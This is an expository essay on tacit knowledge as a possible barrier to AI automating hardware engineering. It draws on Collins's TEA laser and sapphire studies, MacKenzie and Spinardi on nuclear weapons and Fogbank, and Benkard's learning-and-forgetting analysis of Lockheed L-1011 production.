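# Tacit knowledge and teamwork in hardware engineering as a barrier to automation by AI

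## What tacit knowledge is and why it might stop AI from automating engineering

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses but has not put into words, or cannot. By many accounts, hardware engineering (the design of physical products and the processes that make them) involves a lot of tacit knowledge, because engineers learn much of their trade on the job and from colleagues. AI systems learn mostly from what people have written or otherwise recorded, so some forecasters expect tacit knowledge to slow the automation of engineering.

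A carmaker that needs a coolant pump for an electric car sends out a list of requirements for flow, pressure, temperature range, noise, lifetime and price. An engineer who has worked with that customer before knows which figures it will enforce and which ones somebody copied from an older car. The engineer chooses an impeller, a bearing, a seal and a housing, then makes drawings that give a tolerance (the permitted error) for each dimension but rarely the reason for it. Software simulates the flow and the stresses, but a person decides what the model can leave out and whether an odd result reflects the physics or a badly chosen grid. A machinist making the prototype has to clamp the thin-walled housing hard enough to hold it but gently enough not to bend it. When the pump leaks on the test bench after a few hundred heating cycles, a technician who has seen such a leak before checks the lip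 of the seal first. In production, the castings vary from batch to batch, and the people on the line find an assembly order that stops the seal from folding. All this leaves a thick file of models, test reports and work instructions, but a second company that bought the file would still have a good deal to find out for itself.

The pump example is invented, but *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes a real case. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, yet a significant number of the machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute a drop of sweat is enough to wreck a rotor. The remedy was to wear fabric gloves. That instruction fits on one line, but the programme probably took weeks to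 discover it.

### From Polanyi to Collins

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, who started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example, recounted in *To Know is to Be* (Bartholomaei, 2005), was that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say which features they recognised. Police can nonetheless get a likeness from witnesses by showing them noses and mouths to choose from, so what people can tell depends on the tools available. Polanyi also made the stronger claim that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, because formulae, maps and graphs mean nothing without a person able to make sense of them. If he was right, a longer file on the pump would never remove the need for someone who can interpret it.

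A plainer definition is enough here. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whom Carrigan quotes, call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols and can therefore store, copy and transfer it "by impersonal means". They describe tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Most of the difficulty lies in the words in brackets, because people could quickly write down knowledge they have merely neglected to record, but not knowledge that cannot be put into words or symbols.

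In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by what keeps them from being written down. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but people keep it secret or the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. The centrifuge gloves seem to be a clear example. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle or, in the pump example, feeling how hard to clamp the housing. Collective tacit knowledge depends on the shared judgement of a community. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, he argues, but not the judgement of how far the finished product may depart from the ideal. Engineers make similar judgements when they decide that a scratch or a faint whine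 is acceptable.

Collins argued in 2011 that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, and he counted building a machine that does the job as making it explicit. He thought they could not make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allowed that some genius might explain the social tomorrow. Large language models have since learned many social conventions from text, without anyone having explained the social in his sense. So his view may be a poor guide to what machines can do, even if he is right about what people can explain.

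The collective Collins describes is a whole community with its standards, which is larger than a project team. Piore, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work*, notes that the members of a large software project, each working on a separate piece, somehow come to share a picture of the whole without spelling it out. Some of that shared knowledge may be collective in Collins's sense, but a patient person could write down other parts, such as who knows about seals or who remembers why the last housing cracked.

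These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside. Collins points out that all tacit knowledge looks and feels alike to the learner, because the way to get it is to spend time with someone who has it, and because the three kinds mostly occur together. An observer who sees that a technique spreads only where people travel can tell that something was unwritten, but not whether anyone could have written it down.

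### The dispute over codification

Economists asked instead when it is worth turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, which they call codification. Cowan, David and Foray wrote *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) as a "skeptical economist's guide" to the subject because they suspected that their colleagues had begun to call anything uncodified tacit. Their scheme, which Kimble describes in full in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, distinguishes knowledge that people have already articulated, knowledge that they could articulate but have not, and knowledge that nobody can articulate. They set aside the last kind as "not very interesting", since it leaves an economist no choice to analyse. Whether people write down what they could articulate depends on "perceived costs and benefits". On this view, most of what an engineering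 firm leaves unwritten would stay unwritten because the costs of writing it down exceed the benefits.

Codifying knowledge is costly. It requires what Cowan and colleagues call a codebook, an agreed dictionary that lets a reader decode the text. Before anyone can write instructions for a good seal seat, somebody has to settle on terms and measures for surface texture. Then somebody has to write the instructions, resolve disagreements and keep everything consistent as the product changes. This effort is more worthwhile for a stable process than for one that keeps changing, because constant change leaves the codebook always out of date. Cowan and Foray (1997) judged that recent technical change was generally lowering the costs of codification, and software that could record engineers at work and organize their remarks would presumably lower them further.

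Cowan and colleagues thought that many studies showing the importance of tacit knowledge had mistaken written knowledge for tacit knowledge. A group may know its codebook, such as a textbook, so well that nobody opens it any more. A visitor who sees people working fluently without documents then reports a wealth of tacit knowledge, although the knowledge is written down. This matters for AI because a textbook that engineers have stopped consulting can still serve as training data.

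Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) give the best-known reply in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, which distinguishes know-what, or knowledge about the world, from know-how, or skill. They argue that people can rarely codify a body of knowledge completely without losing some of its original characteristics, and that most useful knowledge mixes what can be codified with what can't. This is a weaker claim than saying that some knowledge can't be written down at all. They also deny that codification is always progress. Kimble gives the example of Xerox, whose early attempts at knowledge management recorded how the company thought people should work and left out what they had learned in practice, which later proved vital.

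As a doctoral student, Piore planned to collect the blueprints that factories used to install new equipment, but he found that installation was far more ad hoc than he had expected. The engineers who had designed a machine, or the vendor's staff, got it running on the spot and so became its first operators. They then gradually handed it over to workers with less formal education. Those workers came to understand the machine differently from its designers, had great trouble explaining how they understood it, and often altered the equipment to fit that understanding. This knowledge could not have been written down at the design stage because it did not yet exist. Piore's account is good evidence that such knowledge arises, but it doesn't show well how much depends on that knowledge, because he reports fieldwork rather than measurements.

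The two camps do not seem far apart on the facts about pumps and seals, but they lead to different expectations about automation. If knowledge stays tacit because it costs too much to record, cheaper recording will make more of it available to machines. If some of the knowledge is lost in writing it down, a system that learns from text will lack that part however cheap recording becomes. Firms that depend on knowing how to do what their rivals cannot also have good reason to leave their methods unwritten, or to restrict access to what they do write.

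### Polanyi's paradox and the barrier argument

For decades, programmers had to spell out every step a computer took, so computers could not do tasks that people perform without being able to explain how, even easy ones. The economist David Autor named this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014. Piore takes him to mean that machines would never completely replace the human capacity to form and keep tacit knowledge, and thinks that conclusion is premature.

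Machine learning weakens the paradox because it does not require anyone to state the steps. Developers start with a model that has a very large number of adjustable values. They give it examples, such as photographs labelled with the names of the people in them, compare its answers with the right ones, and repeatedly adjust the values to reduce the error. Computers can now recognise faces, Polanyi's own example, though the people who built these systems can no more say what identifies a face than he could. The trained values resemble tacit knowledge in that no one can read them as a rule, but they do not fit the older definitions neatly because anyone with the file can copy them in minutes.

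What machine learning needs in place of a rule is examples, or else a way to try things and find out how well they worked. Photographs of faces were lying about in the millions. Nobody has a comparable collection of thin-walled housings clamped slightly too hard, with a note of what happened next, and a system that set out to produce one would spend metal and machine time on every attempt. This is where the case for a barrier now rests. Set out as premises, it runs:

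1. Hardware engineering depends on tacit knowledge.
2. That knowledge is missing from the data on which developers train AI.
3. AI cannot acquire it at tolerable cost from records of work, from experts or from its own trials.

It follows that tacit knowledge will hold up the automation of hardware engineering.

Few people who have worked in a factory would deny that engineers now use tacit knowledge. The claim that engineering depends on it is stronger, because some of what looks tacit may be the forgotten textbook that Cowan and colleagues describe. The claim that tacit knowledge is missing from training data is nearly true by definition if the data are text, but much less so if they include drawings, sensor logs, test results and video of people at work. All of these contain traces of an engineer's judgement, even when the engineer never explains it. Whether learning by trial is tolerable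 depends on how long each trial takes and what is being built. A trial that takes a second in simulation may take a week on a test bench, and a firm will accept costs for a new chip factory that it would refuse for a pump. The premises therefore support only a delay, since they don't rule out AI eventually automating engineering. Relational knowledge in particular may be a barrier only until somebody thinks to ask engineers for it.

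The argument also assumes that a machine can replace people only if it has their knowledge. Past mechanisation often replaced workers without reproducing what they knew. Piore recalls Marx's reading of Adam Smith's pin factory, where one worker draws the wire, another cuts it and a third points it. No one could have built a machine to do what the master pin maker did, but once owners had divided the work into separate operations, engineers could build a machine for each, and the master's understanding of the whole was no longer needed. An AI system might likewise redesign the pump so that its housing needs no delicate clamping. But Piore also warns, from the same history, that dividing work into tasks and asking which of them a machine can do hides whatever depends on how the tasks fit together. He thinks most tacit knowledge is of this sort.

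### The learning curve

If engineers cannot state the knowledge, measuring it is awkward. Economists have mostly gone about it indirectly, by watching what happens to the cost of a product as a plant makes more of it. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published figures on how the cost of an airframe fell with the number built. The relation that later writers took from him is the learning curve:

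L = A · E^(−b)

Here L is the labour needed for one unit, E is experience (usually the cumulative number of units made), A is the labour the first unit took, and b sets how fast the labour falls. Doubling E multiplies L by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point. The learning rate is the percentage by which L falls at each doubling. For aircraft assembly it was typically 20%, according to the review *Learning and Experience Curves*, so 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

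Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours. The second then takes 80,000 and the fourth 64,000, which is the pattern that Hirschmann (1964) described to managers: the fourth plane needs 80% of the direct labour of the second. The eighth takes 51,200 hours and the hundredth about 22,700. Each doubling saves the same fraction but takes twice as many aircraft as the one before, which is why progress feels quick at the start of a programme and slow later on. (Wright's own curve was for the cumulative average, as *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a thesis of 1967, records. On that version an average of 80,000 hours over the first two aircraft means that the second took only 60,000.)

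Economists read such curves as a sign of unwritten learning because hours can fall even when the equipment stays the same, which suggests that the improvement comes from what the workers know and how they work together. The classic case is the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where productivity rose by 2% a year for 15 years, about a third in all, with no additional capital investment. The economist Kenneth Arrow attributed this to "learning by doing".

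That reasoning works by elimination, so it depends on having ruled out the other explanations. Engineers on a new aircraft also save labour by building better jigs, correcting the drawings and rewriting the work instructions, all of which are explicit improvements. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve and proposed three explanations for it. The fall is not automatic either. Hirschmann thought it would continue so long as managers encouraged people, or even ordered them, to look for improvements, and the review of learning curves mentions assembly times that stopped dropping or dropped at different rates at different sites. Tacit knowledge and better paperwork explain a falling curve about equally well. But Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that experience faded at a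 maker of commercial aircraft, which is harder to attribute to paperwork because drawings do not lose information.

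## The TEA laser and nuclear weapons: rebuilding from documents

A more direct test of how much engineers leave unwritten is whether other people can build the same thing from their documents. Harry Collins found such a case in the early 1970s, when several British laboratories were trying to build a new kind of laser that a Canadian laboratory had described in print.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

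In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser spread. Physicists wanted to raise the gas pressure in their lasers to get more power, but at higher pressures the electric discharge that drives the laser tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by firing very short pulses across the tube instead of along it. It had its first working laser in 1968 and announced the device in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

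In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two run by the government and five in universities, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed members of all seven, and later of the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Intermediaries did not help either, and Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

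Authors left some details out of their papers on purpose. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article gave enough to prove the feat but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Visitors sometimes got answers only to the questions they thought to ask. Authors left out other details because they did not realise readers would need them. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes builders who had to connect a large, heavy capacitor to the laser's top electrode. Those who had seen a working laser made a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram, which shows how parts connect but not how far apart they should be, naturally stood the capacitor on the bench. This made the lead too long and its inductance too high for the laser to work.

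Too much detail could also mislead builders. One laboratory that already had a laser passed on the equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. A British laboratory then found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The source laboratories could not have said which details mattered, because they did not fully understand the device themselves. One physicist had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

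Collins warned that he had picked a case that suited his argument. The field was new, so physicists had learned little of the necessary skill in their training, and he thought the early articles were meant to do little more than claim priority. A later article was far more thorough, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. One American university was trying to build from it when Collins wrote, though it had begun by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. The study therefore shows that people failed with poor documents, but not how they would have done with good ones. It also does not show that contact was indispensable, since a British government laboratory and a French one had been no more than six months behind Origin in building a more advanced version.

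Two Canadian firms then bought patent rights and began to manufacture the laser. By the time Collins wrote, they had sold one to a British laboratory that had tried and failed to build its own. The laboratory could use the laser without knowing how to build one. The manufacturers still needed that skill, which they had obtained through continuing consultancy from the inventors as well as engineers' drawings. When a device is sold finished, far fewer people need the tacit knowledge to build it, though its manufacturers still do.

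### The sapphire measurements

Competition and secrecy played less of a part in a case that Collins followed at the end of the 1990s. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes physicists looking for a mirror material for gravitational-wave detectors. They wanted one with a high quality factor, or Q, which means it rings for a long time when struck. A team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but for about 20 years nobody in the West got much above 50 million. In a small crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second, a Q of 400 million means the ringing takes nearly an hour to fall to about a third of its strength. At 50 million it takes about seven minutes.

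To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and watches the vibration die away. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the measured Q below the crystal's true value. Physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian colleague, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov came back the following summer, and after another week the group measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

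Most of what the Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov was mundane. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than they did, and used fine Chinese silk instead of steel piano wire. On exploratory runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time from two and a half hours. He also kept making tiny adjustments for days, when they would have accepted the result of a morning's work. The Russians had published that the thread needed grease, and had even suggested pork fat, but the right amount can't be put into exact words. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow physicists found that some people's skin worked better than others', and one entry in their notebook records a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

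Collins accepted that people might never be able to put some knowledge into words, but he did not think any of that kind had passed from Moscow to Glasgow. Much of what did pass could have gone into a paper once somebody had noticed that it mattered. He suggested that authors should at least report how many attempts a result had taken, so that readers would know how long to persist. The visits had also helped the Glasgow group persist, because it came to trust the Russian results months before obtaining one itself. There were other routes to the result. An Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, and Collins thought the measurement was already heading towards "turnkey" methods that would replace the tacit skill.

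### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied Collins's idea to nuclear weapons, a technology most people assumed the world could never lose. They argued that if design stopped and the last designers trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted to build them again would have to repeat much of the original work.

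MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. When it opened in 1943, physicists already had the basic idea and much of the relevant nuclear physics. One of them, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the job would be easy once the nuclear material was available. The first plan for the laboratory was for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because it had taken on more of the processing of materials but mostly because practical tasks that the physicists had thought simple turned out to be hard. They had badly underestimated how much they would need to learn beyond the written physics to build a working bomb. But MacKenzie and Spinardi concede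 that some of the missing knowledge may have been explicit rather than tacit, and that metallurgists and engineers already had it.

They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American and British weapons laboratories. Designers said that even the best computer programs were only approximations, and that they also relied on their own judgement, formed over years of working beside senior colleagues and comparing predictions with tests. By one estimate, a newcomer took five years to become useful. One designer tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". Some older interviewees remembered a voluntary halt to American testing that began in 1958. As senior people left, the remaining staff trusted the computer programs more and more, until a test after the halt showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing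 on the weapons.

Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on tests, which gave them a reason to stress judgement that only testing could maintain. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. This is a fair answer, but nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, so their evidence may apply less to simpler ones, which tolerate more error.

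The record of later national programmes doesn't depend on anyone's testimony. The dates in the table come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, and some are approximate.

| Programme | Start | First test | Significant contact with earlier designers | Set out to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
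| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | None known |

The Soviet team's work is the closest thing to an experiment in building a weapon from documents. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, had supplied a detailed description of an American design. The team decided to copy it, but its leader later recalled that they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many, and he ended up needing many times that number. The British had more than twenty Los Alamos veterans, who helped compile a working manual from memory. The British team still ran into so many practical problems that it spent the last year racing to meet the deadline, and the design it tested differed from the one it had set out to copy.

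Every later programme took longer than the first, even though its members knew from the start that a nuclear weapon could be built, which fits the thesis. But Britain, which had veterans of the first programme, took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had none, so contact with experienced people was clearly not the only factor. The first test of each overseas programme also seems to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against a strong version of their argument. They decline to estimate how many years a lack of tacit knowledge adds, because the totals include the time needed to produce nuclear material and depend on each government's funding and urgency.

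Iraq's nuclear weapons programme is a test case for whether money can make up for missing skill. Its staff searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of their equipment from Western companies, but they still had no weapon after some 15 years, when the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme to inspectors. One assessment called the lack of skilled personnel Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel", although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also forced the programme onto a harder route. Unlike the British laboratory that bought a finished TEA laser, Iraq could buy only tools, and its engineers still had to learn how to use them.

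### Fogbank

No country with nuclear weapons has let its design work lapse for a generation or two, so the thesis remains untested. The closest thing to a test concerns a single material, code-named Fogbank, which the United States needed again in the 2000s to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by US congressional auditors, found that the agency responsible, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), no longer had the knowledge, expertise or facilities to make it. The producers had kept few records in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had since retired or left. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009) also lists the closure of the old plant as a cause.

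NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO's auditors traced much of the delay and cost to management. NNSA had recognised the risk early and planned for it, but its new production plant opened about a year behind an unrealistic schedule, and disagreements over safety rules held it up further. The agency did not practise the process at an existing pilot plant as intended, and it left developing a cheaper, simpler substitute until late. GAO thought that NNSA might have avoided the delay and extra cost if it had followed its own plan. Lost knowledge therefore accounts for only part of the year's delay and the $69 million.

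A 2009 article in the Los Alamos laboratory's own journal, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", gave the technical explanation, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* later drew attention to it. Staff had reconstructed the old process, but the product was not right. They eventually found that the material depended on an impurity, which came from a substance in one of the ingredients. Modern cleaning removed that substance, while the cruder methods of the 1980s had left enough of it in. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered.

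This gap was harder to fill than the ones in the laser papers because no one had the missing knowledge. Better records of what the makers knew would not have helped, and neither would interviews with the retired staff, who had never noticed what the process depended on. The old process worked because its ingredients happened to contain enough of an impurity, and it stopped working when somebody made them purer. Once the new staff had identified the impurity, they could document and control it, so they ended up understanding the process better than their predecessors had.

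In August 2009 NNSA announced that it had solved the production problems and called the new material "as good as, if not better than, the original product". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the statement. Supporters of new warheads cited the loss as a reason to stop refurbishing old ones, while Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which favours disarmament, concluded from the recovery that the job had only needed some emphasis. The facts don't support either position very strongly. The recovery was slow and expensive for one material, but it took place inside an organisation that had never stopped working on warheads, which is a much easier situation than the one MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

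### What three physicists could do on paper

An American experiment of the 1960s seems at first to contradict this argument. The Livermore laboratory, the second US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, it recruited three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons, and they produced a credible design from unclassified sources. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves mention reports that undergraduates drafted roughly feasible designs from public documents.

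Livermore's Nth Country Experiment is good evidence that trained physicists could produce a basic weapon design on paper without working beside an experienced designer. But the three physicists were beginners only in weapons. Each had years of training in how to use physics, which is itself partly tacit, and they did not have to build anything. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists physicists as one of the things a country needs for a nuclear weapon, along with chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. The Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble in those other areas, and the three physicists would probably have had the same trouble if they had tried to build their design.

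Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has revised the uninvention thesis in a way that helps explain the difference. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote mainly about the judgement that older designers pass on to younger ones. Sims locates tacit knowledge in the dealings between groups of specialists, each of which has to know what the others can do and what they need to be told. According to the earlier interviews, Livermore's designers in the late 1980s were handling 150 to 200 enquiries a month for each weapon system from factories that had found a nick or a scratch on a part. The factory staff could not tell whether a scratch mattered, and the designers could judge that only if somebody described it to them properly. Three physicists with a library do not have to learn to work with other groups in this way. If Sims is right, a country could keep its best designers and still lose much of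 its ability to make weapons by closing the factories they worked with. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, together with its materials and institutions.

In all these cases except the paper exercise, documents alone were not enough for the people who had them at the time. However, some of the documents were flawed, some deliberately. Nearly everyone who kept trying eventually succeeded, either with help from people who had done it before or by experiment. A British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working TEA laser but gave up when they could not get it to work, and war cut the Iraqi programme short. The Soviet and Chinese teams succeeded without an experienced designer to learn from, so trial and error can replace contact with experienced people, though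 it took them several years and a very large staff.

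## The Lockheed L-1011: experience gained and lost on an aircraft line

The makers of Fogbank had stopped production for years before anyone found out what they had lost. Aircraft manufacturers record how many hours of labour each aircraft takes, so researchers can look for smaller losses in an organisation that never stopped work. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-bodied airliners in California between 1970 and 1984. Benkard used the company's labour records to test for organisational forgetting, the loss of production experience over time.

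### Hours that fell and then rose

The records cover the hours that Lockheed's workers in California spent making parts, assembling each aircraft and testing it in flight. They leave out the wing and other large pieces from subcontractors, and Benkard dropped the last 12 aircraft because their records were incomplete. For the first five years, the hours per aircraft fell much as a learning curve predicts. Aircraft number 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at number 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980.

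A simple learning curve cannot produce a rise like this, because it measures experience by the number of aircraft built so far, which never goes down. Benkard fitted such a curve to the first 112 aircraft, and it matched them well, with a learning rate of 30%. When he fitted it to all 238, the rate dropped to 18% and the curve missed the rise.

He first tested explanations other than forgetting. The machinists went on strike for the last three months of 1977, but output was already very low by then, and hours per aircraft peaked more than two years later. That peak came when output reached its second high. If the cause had been idle workers whom Lockheed kept on during the slump, the peak should have come when output was lowest. Adding the production rate to the equation, to allow for economies of scale, helped only a little.

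The L-1011 is useful for studying forgetting because Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. The market for airliners was volatile in the 1970s, and the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 was a very similar aircraft. Most earlier data came from military contracts, which tend to run at a steady pace, and this makes forgetting very hard to detect. Benkard notes that the same figures could fit either a learning rate of 20% with no forgetting or a rate of 25% with 5% forgetting.

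### A model in which experience decays

Benkard kept the learning curve but changed the definition of experience. In the version he adopted, which Argote, Beckman and Epple had introduced in 1990 in a study of wartime shipyards, a firm carries only part of its experience over from one month to the next:

E(t) = δ · E(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E(t) is the firm's experience in month t, q(t−1) is the number of aircraft it finished in the month before, and δ is the share of experience that survives a month. If δ is 1, no experience fades and E is the running total of aircraft finished. If δ is 0.96, an aircraft finished last month counts as one, one finished a year before that counts as about 0.6, and one finished five years before that counts as less than 0.1.

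The next step was to allow for different models. Lockheed made four versions of the L-1011, three of which had the same fuselage. The fourth, the L-1011-500, went into production in 1978 with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment and galley. Benkard gave the three older versions one stock of experience and the -500 another, and let each aircraft of one type add a fraction θ to the stock for the other:

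E₁(t) = δ · E₁(t−1) + q₁(t−1) + θ · q₅₀₀(t−1)

E₅₀₀(t) = δ · E₅₀₀(t−1) + q₅₀₀(t−1) + θ · q₁(t−1)

The fraction θ is the spillover, the share of experience with one product that helps with another. The hours L needed to build the next aircraft follow the usual learning curve, L = A · E^(−b), where E is the stock of experience for that aircraft's type.

Benkard estimated δ at 0.96 a month, so about 61% of the experience a firm has at the start of a year remains at the end. He estimated b at 0.63, so hours fall by about 35% when experience doubles, and other versions of the model give learning rates as high as 40%. These rates look much faster than the 20% usually given for aircraft, but a stock of experience that shrinks over time is harder to double than a running total.

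In the model, a fall in orders can raise the labour hours needed per aircraft. Suppose, as an invented example, that a line has experience equal to 80 aircraft when orders collapse, and that it finishes one aircraft every two months for the next two years. It has built 12 more aircraft, but its experience has dropped to the equivalent of about 38 aircraft, and the next one takes about 60% more labour than before the slump.

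The spillover estimate was about 0.70, so the first -500 could draw on only 70% of the experience available to another aircraft of the older type. Since 0.70^(−0.63) is about 1.25, it took about 25% more labour than that aircraft would have. If Lockheed had gone on building the two types in equal numbers, each would have needed about 11% more labour than if the company had built only one type at the same overall rate. Benkard was surprised that so much experience failed to carry over between two such similar aircraft made in the same plants. He took 70% as an upper limit for what might carry over between two entirely different aircraft.

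Something similar may have happened with the F-35 fighter, which the manufacturer builds in three versions at the same time on a single basic airframe. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, estimated a learning rate of about 9% for the F-35A, compared with about 14% for the F-22A and the Super Hornet. These rates are based on the cost of each aircraft, which depends on many things besides the hours worked on the line.

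Benkard's full model leaves about 7% of the variation in the L-1011's labour hours unexplained, compared with about 45% for the simple learning curve. But a simple curve that assumed every aircraft took more labour once there were two types on the line fit nearly as well, so fit alone does not show which explanation is right. Benkard rejected the second explanation because hours had started to rise before the -500 arrived. The -500 also became steadily less efficient to build for about two years after its arrival, although the range of models had not changed and output was rising.

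### Where the experience went

Lockheed used the same plants throughout the programme. Aircraft makers also avoid changing their methods once production has started, because executives believe that even an improvement can reduce productivity by disrupting workers' routines. (Lockheed once moved another aircraft, the P-3 patrol plane, to a new site mid-production, with disastrous results.) The drawings and tools for the L-1011 were presumably still there in 1980, so the lost experience was most likely held by people.

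Benkard begins with layoffs. When orders fall, an aircraft maker lets workers go, and when orders recover it often cannot rehire the same people. The union contract made this worse. Under "bumping rights", a worker with enough seniority could ask for a better job when one opened, and the company had to fill vacancies from its existing workforce where possible, even if that meant retraining people. Each move created another vacancy, so one opening could affect as many as ten positions. In a layoff, senior workers took the jobs of junior ones, who displaced others in turn. Lockheed could therefore lose its experience of a task even when the worker who had that experience was still at the company in another job. Managers indicated that the company had itself brought on the 1977 strike to try to end these rules, and that it then gave in.

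Some workers may have forgotten parts of their work, because a single assembly could take them up to four weeks and they rarely repeated certain tasks when output was low. Benkard had no employment records and inferred experience from output alone, so his data cannot separate forgetting by individuals from forgetting by the organisation. He doubted that any individual's skill would fade by 39% in a year, and thought turnover had to account for much of the loss.

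Newcomers can also lower average experience, even when nobody forgets or leaves. López and Suñé, in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, followed a line where workers cut salted cod with mechanical saws, and recorded who was working on every shift for about a year. The equipment, layout and supervisors stayed the same, but the firm took on temporary cutters for the seasonal peaks. Beginners worked very cautiously near the blade, and productivity fell although the line's total output kept growing. Building airliners is very different work, but dilution would fit Lockheed's record, since its hours peaked while it was expanding again. Newspapers at the time reported that the company was having great difficulty raising production. But when Benkard tested whether speeding up the line raised the hours, he found a weak effect that disappeared once he allowed for forgetting.

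### What a permanent store of experience would be worth

Benkard's estimates also make it possible to put a rough value on keeping experience. Over the whole programme Lockheed built an average of 19.8 aircraft a year, or 1.65 a month. On a line that runs steadily at that rate, experience grows until the amount lost each month equals the amount gained:

0.04 · E = 1.65, so E = 1.65 / 0.04 ≈ 41

However many aircraft the line goes on to build, it never does better than a line that has built 41 and remembers them all. Compare it with a line that has built 150 and forgotten nothing. With an exponent of 0.63, the ratio of the labour they need is

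(150 / 41)^0.63 ≈ 2.3

so the line that forgets needs about 2.3 times as much labour per aircraft.

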